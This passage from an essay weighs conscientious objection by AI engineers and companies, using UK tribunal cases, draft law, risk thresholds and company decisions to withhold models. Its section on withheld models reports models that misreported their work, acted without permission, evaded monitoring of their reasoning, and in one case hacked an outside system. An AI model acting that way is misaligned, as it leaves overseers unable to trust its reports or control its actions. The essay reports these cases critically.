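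The tribunal drew five criteria from earlier cases. An engineer's claim that "this model is unsafe" would probably meet four of them.

| Criterion | Would "this model is unsafe" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The person genuinely holds the belief | Yes, if the engineer is sincere |
| It is a belief, not an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information | Doubtful |
| It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour | Probably, if the danger is to the public |
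| It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance | Usually, if the engineer can explain it |
| It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights | Almost certainly |

The distinction between belief and opinion comes from the case of a magistrate who asked not to hear cases in which he might have to place children with same-sex couples. According to a case note, *McClintock v Department for Constitutional Affairs*, he argued that researchers had not studied such placements enough and called them "social experiments". He lost the case. He had not rejected the placements on principle, and he accepted that further research might change his mind. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe because of its test results, and would think otherwise if later results were better, is in much the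 same position.

In an even closer tribunal case, a woman refused to return to her workplace in July 2020 because she feared catching Covid-19 and passing it to her partner, who was at high risk. The judge accepted that her fear was genuine but held that a fear of physical harm, with views on how to reduce the risk, was not a belief in the legal sense, as Local Government Lawyer's *Fear of catching Covid-19 not a philosophical belief* reports. He also found that her concern was too personal to meet the "weighty and substantial" criterion. A developer worried about the public would do better on that criterion, but a tribunal might still find that the worry was not a belief.

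The objector's lawyer would therefore do better to start from a moral principle. Dev, the engineer in the earlier example, thinks no company may impose a 1-in-1,000 chance of mass death on people who never agreed to it. That is a belief about how companies should behave, and no test result could refute it. Ana accepts risks of up to 1 in 1,000 and objects only because she estimates this one at 1 in 100. A tribunal could easily call that estimate an opinion based on present information.

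Dev would still have to connect his principle to this model. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *London Ambulance Service NHS Trust v Mr Ricky Garrett* (2026), an ambulance worker believed that everyone should be treated equally whatever their colour or culture. His employer disciplined him partly over comments he made while rejecting the idea of systemic racism. A lower tribunal decided that this rejection manifested his belief in equal treatment, but the appeal tribunal overturned that decision. Someone can believe in equal treatment and also think that systemic racism exists. Similarly, Dev's employer could argue that his principle implies nothing about how dangerous this model is, and that he was dismissed over his estimate of the danger.

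When Garrett was asked under questioning what would change his mind about systemic racism, he described the evidence he would need. His employer's barrister also treated this answer as a sign that he held only an opinion. The lower tribunal wasn't persuaded, but the tactic is awkward for engineers, because a good engineer should be able to say what would change her mind, and in a British tribunal her answer could count against her.

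Nicholson succeeded with a belief that combined a scientific claim and a way of living. An objector like Coxon, who thinks the whole race towards superintelligence is heading for disaster, might also succeed. An objection to a single release is harder to protect, because the tribunal has said that the more narrowly someone defines a belief, the less likely it is to qualify. But success would not show that the objector was right. UK Human Rights Blog points out that if acceptance of climate change is a belief, so is its denial. A colleague who believed just as deeply that AI is safe could claim the same protection.

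### One war, one release

American draft law raised a similar problem. Gillette told the authorities that he would fight to defend the United States, or in a peacekeeping war sponsored by the United Nations, but not in Vietnam. Louis Negre, a devout Catholic, went through infantry training partly to hear the army's reasons for the war, then concluded that it was unjust and that his faith forbade him to take part. Nobody questioned either man's sincerity. The Supreme Court ruled against both in Gillette v United States (1971), by eight votes to one. Haile (2019) explains that the Court based its decision on the wording of the statute, which exempted only men opposed to "war in any form".

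In the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Thurgood Marshall also gave reasons why Congress might sensibly have drawn the line there. A person can object to a particular war because of its purpose, its legality, the weapons used or the likely result, and events may soon remove the objection. Draft boards would have had trouble separating conscience from ordinary political disagreement. If two men had the same objection, the more articulate or better advised one might win the exemption. Marshall feared that people would become bitter if the choice of who went to war seemed unfair. He added that Congress could reasonably have exempted these men too.

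All of this could happen at an AI company. An engineer may object because of one disputed test, and a fix may resolve the objection within days. A senior researcher will usually argue the case better than a nervous new graduate, and excusing the researcher while disciplining the graduate is likely to cause bitterness there too.

Marshall's warning in Gillette gives employers a good reason to apply the same rules to everyone, but the comparison with the draft gives them little reason to turn away every selective objector. When a draft board excused one man, another had to go to war in his place, whereas a colleague who takes over an engineer's task faces no comparable burden. A company can also check the facts more easily than a draft board could judge the war in Vietnam, because the dispute is often about the company's own test results. And an engineer who will return to the task once the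 safeguards work is easier to accommodate than a pacifist who will never fight.

### Must the reasons be good ones?

Marshall also worried about objectors who relied on factual beliefs that most people would think mistaken. In the draft cases, a board could ask whether a man sincerely held his belief, but not whether it was true. The American bioethicist Robert Card thinks hospitals should ask for more than sincerity. Under his "reasonability view", set out in *The Inevitability of Assessing Reasons in Debates about Conscientious Objection in Medicine*, medical professionals must publicly state their objection and their reasons, and submit both to critical evaluation, before they receive an exemption. He argues, in a passage Wicclair (2019) quotes, that objections rest on moral beliefs, and that the validity of a moral belief depends on whether it can be justified. Card would also refuse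 an exemption to a doctor whose reasons depended on a factual mistake, such as a misunderstanding of what a drug does.

The philosopher Jason Marsh replied that Card's standard is either too hard or too easy to meet. *Philosophical Failure and the Reasonability View of Conscientious Objection* (2023) notes that medical objections often depend on religious or metaphysical claims, and it is hard to see how a review board could settle them. Card responded with criteria for the board to use.

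There is also a case for asking only whether the objection is genuine, because a person forced to do something she believes is gravely wrong suffers much the same damage to her integrity whether or not her facts are right. William Douglas, dissenting in Gillette, cited a Catholic version of this argument, which holds that people cannot tell whether their own settled conscience is mistaken, so they must follow it either way. But the same teaching makes an exception for someone who makes little effort to find out what is true.

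Card's approach suits AI companies better than hospitals in one respect, because a board can check whether a model gave useful help with a weapon, whereas it can't test when a human life begins. However, a company's own board would probably consist of shareholders who want the release to go ahead, which makes the approach less suitable for AI companies than for hospitals in that respect. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent the objector from giving her reasons to anyone else.

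A sensible standard would depend on what the objector is asking for. If she wants a different task, the company loses little by tolerating a mistake, and an honest belief should be enough once she has made a reasonable effort to check the facts. If she wants the company to withhold the model, a mistake will hurt customers and perhaps patients, so her reasons should hold up under questioning by people who disagree with her.

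### How much risk is too much?

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years, suggests a limit on the acceptable chance of a catastrophe. His example is the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth, until calculations convinced them it would not. Saunders says he could have accepted the test on that evidence, but that a 1-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. For AI, he wants the expected benefits to exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, because the estimates could easily be wrong.

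Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then imagines the whole world in the car and calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average.

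He takes this figure seriously but not as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He declines to state his own limit, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, since AI might also save humanity from other dangers.

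Aaronson's 2% is twenty times Saunders's figure, but the two are not directly comparable because Aaronson's covers AI development as a whole, while Saunders was considering a single decision. Häggström warns against applying a number like Aaronson's to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk over those 35 releases to 2%, developers would have to limit the risk from each one to about 1 in 1,700, which is stricter than Saunders's figure.

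The size of a possible harm also affects how likely that harm must be to justify an objection. Suppose someone sets the threshold at five expected deaths, the number in Carla and Dev's disagreement.

| Deaths if the worst happens | Probability that gives five expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 10 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1.6 billion |

Following this table mechanically would be unwise. Few people would accept a 1-in-10 chance of killing 50 people for the sake of a better chatbot. At the other end, nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 1.6 billion, and the chance of a mistake in the calculation is far greater than that. Still, the table shows why an engineer who fears that a product will harm a few users needs evidence that the harm is likely, while one who fears a pandemic may reasonably object even if the chance is remote.

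It also matters who bears the burden of proof. Häggström puts it on developers, who must show before a release that the risk is small. The night before the Challenger launch, Lund was instead expected to show that launching was unsafe. If the company bears the burden, an objector needs only to find a serious gap in its safety case.

Saunders ranks the kinds of safety evidence a company might offer. A mathematical proof would be best, though he thinks it impossible for AI. A precise theory of the risk comes next, followed by a safety argument that scientists broadly accept, backed by testing. Extensive tests for dangerous abilities that find none are weaker. Where a catastrophe is possible, he finds it unacceptable for a company to patch one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, because nobody then knows how many similar problems remain. He ranks "vibes" last, meaning a general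 feeling among people who have used the model that it is probably fine.

A literal demand for proof of safety would prevent every release. Häggström himself points out that no finite amount of testing can cover all the situations in which a model will operate. Saunders doubts that developers will understand their systems well enough to guarantee an acceptable level of risk, and reluctantly settles for weighing safety against benefits. Still, a company should need much better evidence of safety when a mistake could kill millions than when it could embarrass a few customers.

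### When one person can decide for everyone

Häggström considers whether AI companies need the consent of everyone they put at risk. He concludes that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. Vetoes can cause a similar problem inside a company.

Suppose ten reviewers independently examine a safe model, and any one of them can block it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it unsafe, the chance that all ten judge it safe is 0.9^10, or about 35%. There is therefore about a 65% chance that at least one reviewer blocks it.

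Suppose ten firms have each developed the same dangerous model, and any one of them can release it. If each firm independently has a 30% chance of wrongly judging the model safe, the chance that all ten hold it back is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore about 97%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take an action alone, the person most optimistic about it decides for everyone, so the group acts more often than it should. If any member can veto the action, the most worried person decides, and the group acts less often than it should. Adding more people makes both problems worse, even if everyone is careful and unselfish.

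Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent. But reviewers often read the same test report, and firms use similar methods and hire each other's staff. If the ten reviewers always made the same mistakes, they would block the safe model only 10% of the time. If the ten firms always made the same mistakes, they would release the dangerous model 30% of the time. The true figures are probably between these and the ones calculated assuming independence.

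A company could reduce false alarms by requiring three objections before it blocks a model. With the same ten independent reviewers, the chance of blocking the safe model would fall from 65% to about 7%. But the company would also miss more real dangers. If each reviewer has only a 20% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it about 89% of the time, but at least three will notice it only about 32% of the time. A company might reasonably accept quite a few false alarms, because blocking a safe model usually just delays its release, while releasing a dangerous one may do irreversible harm.

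Anyone with the power to act alone should ask why others with the same evidence have decided differently. A firm about to release a model its competitors have held back has a reason to stop and find out what worried them. An engineer who objects alone should likewise ask what her colleagues know that she doesn't, but she needn't assume they all disagree with her, since some may have kept quiet to protect their jobs or shares.

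Most employees who refuse don't have a veto, so the 65% figure doesn't apply to them. The exceptions are a chief executive, a specialist whom nobody can replace, and a group of employees large enough to halt the work together. An engineer without a veto can reasonably decline a task on weaker evidence than she would need to justify stopping a release.

People without a veto can still influence the rules. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew was at the Critical level. A senior executive raised the possibility of wanting to deploy one. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing High or Critical models unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted that commitment.

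### What a well-founded objection looks like

An objector doesn't have to be certain of disaster. In Negre's case, Douglas cited a Catholic ethics textbook whose standard is "prudential" certainty, meaning reasons strong enough to satisfy a normally prudent person in an important matter. Fears based on bare possibilities don't meet that standard. An engineer can be prudentially certain that a risk is too high and still think the model will most likely do no harm.

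A developer who refuses to ship a system should be able to point to evidence that other people can examine. She should also say how uncertain she is, preferably with a range. For example, she might write that the model completed a simulated break-in in 6 of 20 attempts, and that she puts the chance of a serious attack within a year of release at between 1% and 10%. Colleagues can then dispute the test, the estimate, or the inference from the test to the estimate.

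Finally, she should say what would change her mind. She might agree to help with the release if the new safeguards stopped all but one of 200 further attempts and an outside team got the same result. She would be wise to state her moral limit separately, for example that nobody should release a model with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing such an attack. Her estimate of the risk can then change with the evidence while the limit stays the same. This is clearer for her colleagues, and safer if she ever has to persuade a British tribunal that she holds a belief.

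The Thiokol engineers came close to this standard before the Challenger launch. They had evidence from an earlier flight, admitted they couldn't quantify the danger, and named a temperature at which they would accept a launch.

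## When a company withholds a model, is it acting on conscience or strategy?

Companies that withhold a model usually cite safety, and the decision often helps them in other ways. A manager who doubts an engineer's sincerity can read her old messages and ask what she has given up. A company's sincerity is harder to judge, because many people contribute to its decisions for different reasons. Philosophers also disagree about whether a company can hold moral beliefs.

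### Can a company have a conscience?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can hold a judgement that most of its members reject. Their argument starts from a voting problem. Three executives might agree, for example, that their company should withhold a model if the danger is serious and the safeguards are inadequate.

| | Is the danger serious? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Withhold the model? |
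|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the executives vote directly on whether to release the model, the company releases it and contradicts its own answers to the first two questions. If they vote only on the first two questions and apply their rule to the results, the company withholds the model even though two of the three would have released it. List and Pettit think an organisation that can keep its judgements consistent in this way is an agent in its own right. They hold it morally responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the reasons on each side, and controls what it does.

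An AI company with a testing team, a safety committee and a chief executive who can stop a launch seems to meet the conditions for moral responsibility, so it is fair to praise or blame the company for what it releases. But having a conscience in the ordinary sense also requires being able to suffer from acting against one's core beliefs. Wicclair wanted hospitals to spare doctors that harm, but a company can't feel regret about a release.

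The US Supreme Court came closest to recognising a corporate conscience in Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores (2014). The Green family, owners of the Hobby Lobby craft shops, believed that four kinds of contraceptive could end a pregnancy, and did not want the company's health insurance to pay for them. The justices ruled five to four that a federal law on religious freedom protected closely held companies like theirs. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that people use a corporation to pursue their own ends, so protecting the company's religious freedom protects its owners. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, quoting an earlier opinion that corporations "have no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings".

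Alito's reasoning gives little help to an AI company. The law he applied concerned religion, and he thought the unrelated shareholders of a large listed company were unlikely to agree to run it on shared religious beliefs. Anthropic has had such shareholders since it went public.

Sceptics think that only the people in a company can have a conscience. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued that people form the intentions behind corporate acts and carry them out, so moral responsibility belongs to them. He has a good point about motives. One executive may vote to withhold a model because she fears that it will kill people, and another because he fears a lawsuit, so both fears explain the company's decision. But whether or not a company can have a conscience, it is more useful for outsiders to ask if it would still have withheld the model had its commercial interests favoured release.

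### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity-seeking

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text, but published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

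This broke sharply with custom. AI researchers normally put their software online so that others can check and build on it, and their careers depend on publishing. Shevlane's dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Shevlane writes that AI systems usually leave the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific knowledge rather than hazardous machines.

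Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, complained that OpenAI was spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. OpenAI did need attention, since it set up a company to take investors' money the following month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. However, withholding the model annoyed the researchers OpenAI hoped to recruit, and letting everyone try it would also have been a good way to get attention. OpenAI had also written in its 2018 charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce how much it published.

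Shevlane found that staged release depends on coordination, since a delay achieves little if someone else publishes an equivalent model. A student in Munich tried to reproduce GPT-2 that summer and decided not to publish the result. Two recent graduates of Brown University did publish a copy in August. When OpenAI released the full model in November, after a nine-month delay, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is poor evidence that OpenAI's fear was insincere, because it had presented the delay as an experiment under uncertainty.

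OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online interface, which let the company watch for abuse, cut off abusers, and charge for access. Since then, keeping a model's inner workings private has served both safety and revenue, so an outsider can't infer the motive from that decision alone.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. The company released it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (small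 units of text) and $125 per million output tokens, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic published a good deal of evidence. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model card ran to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling generally. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. The model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

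Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing", a charge similar to one others had made about OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. The security firm AISLE reported that small, freely available models could find some of the same flaws when its staff showed them the relevant code. That weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was unique, though finding the right code among millions of lines is a large part of the work. Other critics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such an expensive model to everyone. The restriction also gave some of the world's richest companies early use of the strongest model, and several of them were major Anthropic customers, suppliers or investors.

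Anthropic had never promised to keep such abilities from the public permanently. In a statement that WaveSpeed quotes, it said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of that class safely and at scale. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

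A cynic could say that Anthropic called the model dangerous only until it had a product ready to release. Anthropic could answer that it used the two months to build the missing safeguards and to let defenders repair their software. Both accounts predict a public launch in June. To decide between them, an outsider would need to know how much the safeguards had improved and whether Anthropic would have waited longer if they hadn't.

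### GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a refusal, because the company cancelled a launch planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story of 28 September, described a model meant to handle more complex tasks without human help. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

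Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report, called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. The model wrote better and finished more of its tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products. Jain told Reuters that the company wanted development to be safe internally too, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

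The cancellation cost OpenAI less than it first appeared to. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model that it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI hoped to build later models from the same base as the cancelled one. The company also had legal and political reasons for caution. Florida's attorney general had been suing it since June, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* noted that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on AI agents that act outside their instructions.

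OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model blocked more high-risk hacking requests by default, which made it less useful for legitimate security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But one of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra remained. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

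This may be less inconsistent than it looks, because the system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 and not with the cancelled GPT-6.1, which may have been much worse. Failing to mention an obstacle may also be less serious than lying about an action. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing all three models' results on the same honesty tests and the score it requires for release. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had become less willing to wait.

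Outsiders have less evidence about Meta's motives. In September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported. He said this while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A voluntary delay helps a company argue that it doesn't need to be forced. The concern may well have been genuine, since Meta had disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes the incident, which Meta blamed on an outside testing company's misconfiguration. It would be a guess to say that this incident caused the delay.

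### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over how the department could use Claude, a family of models that Anthropic had already released. The department, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

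He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, however good the technology became. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI was not reliable enough for them, so better technology might remove it. Anthropic was willing to do a great deal of other military work, unlike the engineers who had opposed Google's Pentagon contract because they didn't want their work used in war.

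The government punished Anthropic for the refusal. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures later that month.

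Defence officials argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That worry is reasonable when the military can't replace the supplier, but a company that turns down a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, as it did. The dispute won Anthropic many admirers, and its app reached the top of Apple's download chart within days, which could suggest a strategic motive. But Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused, and the losses it was threatened with were far larger than the contract's value.

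The dispute also fits the definition of conscientious objection better than any of the decisions to withhold a model. A customer with great power over Anthropic made a demand that the company refused on moral grounds, whereas nobody had demanded that OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Other reasons to hold back

A company can benefit from withholding a model in at least six ways unrelated to conscience, and each would lead it to behave a little differently.

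A company worried about lawsuits has reason to withhold a model whose faults its staff have recorded, because the records could become evidence in court, but it also has reason to publish as little about those faults as it can. A company worried that thieves will steal the model, or that rivals will train their own on its answers, would restrict access even if the model were harmless to the public. A company that restricts access because it is short of computing power will lift the restriction when it gets more chips, whether or not its safeguards have improved.

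Reputation can push a company either way. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises to customers that it is very powerful, while a scandal after a release drives them away. Share offerings have a similarly mixed effect, because investors want sales but dislike surprises. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI paused some of its work in August and Anthropic insisted that it had no need to slow down. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until next year. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing of that launch is at least as suspicious as that of the earlier cancellation.

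Regulation gives companies a sixth motive. They can use voluntary restraint to persuade lawmakers that a new law is unnecessary, or to support a law that they already comply with but that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

A company that withholds a model to avoid lawsuits or theft may also have a moral motive, since a conscientious company would want to avoid them too. Outsiders learn most about a company's motives when conscience and profit conflict, just as they learn more about an employee who gives up shares than about one who gives up something worthless.

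### Five tests of a company's motives

A rule that the company published before testing the model is useful because managers can't easily adjust it to suit the decision they want, but it has to be specific enough that the company could break it. If the company gives up something significant by withholding the model, a purely strategic explanation is less likely. Published evidence lets experts judge whether the danger was serious, and outside checking shows that the company didn't just choose the most convenient results. Consistency is most informative after a competitor has released a similar model or accepted the terms that the company refused, because that is when the company has the most to lose by holding back.

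| Case | Rule stated beforehand | Real cost | Published evidence | Outside checking | Consistency when rivals moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A general statement in OpenAI's charter | Goodwill among researchers, but few lost sales | A paper, sample texts and later reports | Some, by university partners | OpenAI released the full model after others had published a copy |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | None that required the restriction | About two months of general sales | A 244-page model card | Yes, by a British government institute | Anthropic launched a public model of the same class, with safeguards |
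| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A general bar for safety and alignment | A cancelled launch, softened by GPT-6.1 Sol | Jain's explanation of the two faults | Unclear | OpenAI launched a successor with a related fault |
| Muse, 2026 | Unclear | A later launch | Mainly Zuckerberg's statement | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pentagon terms, 2026 | Yes, two exclusions that Anthropic already applied | A large contract and a threat to other business | Public statements by both sides | A judge reviewed the punishment, not the claim about weapons | Anthropic held its position after OpenAI made an agreement |

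Anthropic wrote in the model card for Mythos Preview that its safety framework had not required it to restrict the model. A generous reader would say that the company did more than its rules demanded. But because the restriction was voluntary, nothing would oblige the company to do the same again.

Published evidence and outside checking mostly show whether the danger was real, while cost and consistency are better evidence of motive. Mythos Preview does well on the first two and less well on the others, so it is reasonable to believe Anthropic about the danger but doubt that it sacrificed much. The Pentagon refusal is the best evidence of principle in the table, because Anthropic lost a great deal by refusing and held its position after a competitor had made a deal. GPT-6.1 Astra falls between the two. OpenAI gave up a launch at an awkward moment, but a purely commercial company facing lawsuits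 and a Senate hearing might have done the same.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra makes its standard for withholding models harder to identify. Fortune (2026) described Astra as the first model at the framework's Critical level for hacking that OpenAI planned to release, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company admitted the model was substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning. OpenAI released Astra in September with extra safeguards, then withheld its successor the same month for dishonesty and overstepping its authority. OpenAI could defend both decisions, but it would need to explain why a fault that makes a model harder to supervise was acceptable in Astra but not in its successor.

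### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023, Anthropic made a specific commitment in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to pause training more powerful models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. It removed that commitment in February 2026, the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

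Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to commit to stopping alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on its models' risks.

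Kaplan's argument deserves to be taken seriously. A promise that managers expect to break is worse than no promise, and Anthropic changed its policy openly instead of quietly ignoring it. The Mythos Preview decision two months later suggests the company was still willing to hold a model back.

Anthropic is still free to pause, but outsiders cannot infer from this what it will do, because every company has the same freedom. The old pledge was valuable because it applied when pausing would hurt the company. The new condition does not seem very conscientious, because it excuses the company from pausing in a close race, when pausing would hurt it most and commercial pressure is most likely to distort its judgement. If every developer adopted the same condition and no one had a significant lead, none of them would ever have to stop.

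Anthropic can fairly reply that an engineer who refuses alone doesn't hand the future to a more reckless engineer. It can also say that it is trying to change the conditions that make a lone pause futile. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep up, and Altman agreed. A company that would pause if its rivals did, and works hard to get them to agree, may be acting on conscience. That motive would be easier to believe if Anthropic stated in advance how large a lead it considers significant and let an outsider measure it.

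## Does refusing still make sense if someone else will ship the system?

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because it expected less careful rivals to carry on. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a fictional chemist, George, who faces a similar problem. George has a doctorate but no job, and his health is poor. His wife works to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, but George says he can't take it because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George declines, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

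A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce overall, will tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams disagreed, and he also disliked how obvious utilitarians made the answer look. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connected this with integrity, by which he meant acting from the convictions at the centre of one's life. If George must set aside his opposition to weapons whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more well-being, his actions no longer come from his own convictions.

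Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. An AI developer who fears thousands of deaths may have to ask whether her situation is more like George's or Jim's.

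Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can reply that George's refusal does nothing for the people the weapons might kill. If it speeds up the research, it leaves them worse off, and George seems to care more about avoiding guilt than about them. This reply is powerful if George knows what will happen, as Williams's story stipulates, but a real engineer seldom knows. Her replacement might work more slowly or also refuse, and the manager who tells her that refusing is pointless has an interest in getting the work done.

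### Taking part without making a difference

A consequentialist cares a great deal about replaceability, the likelihood that someone else will do the work if the objector does not. On the complicity view, contributing to a wrong is wrong even if the group could easily replace the contributor.

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in what a group does share responsibility for it, even if their own part made no difference. He uses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 as an example. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had refused to fly. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would be responsible for the firestorm, but Kutz thinks they all are. On his view, an engineer who helps to release a dangerous model shares responsibility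 for the harm, even if a colleague would otherwise have finished the task.

The complicity view needs a limit, because anyone who pays for a chatbot contributes a little to AI development. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has compared building advanced AI to using it. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects the comparison because a customer has only a marginal economic effect, while a developer actively works on the dangerous technology itself. Kutz's emphasis on intention supports Zvi. It also distinguishes a researcher trying to make a model more capable from a tester trying to find its faults, though the tester's position is worse if managers mainly use the tests to make a reckless release look respectable.

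Complicity gives an engineer a reason to refuse, but other reasons might outweigh it. It could be worth accepting a small share in a wrong to prevent a much larger one, so she still needs some idea of what she would achieve by staying.

### Estimating the difference

Suppose that a release would do 100 units of harm and that an engineer who stays at the company could reduce this by 3. Refusing averts more harm on average than staying if it has more than a 3% chance of stopping the release, and less if the chance is below 3%. With a 5% chance, for example, refusing averts an average of 5 units.

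Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer.

| Assumption | Average gain from refusing | Average gain from staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal stops the release 5% of the time | 5 | 3 | Refuse |
| Refusal stops it 2% of the time | 2 | 3 | Stay |
| As above, but her successor would also reduce the harm by 2 | 2 | 1 | Refuse |
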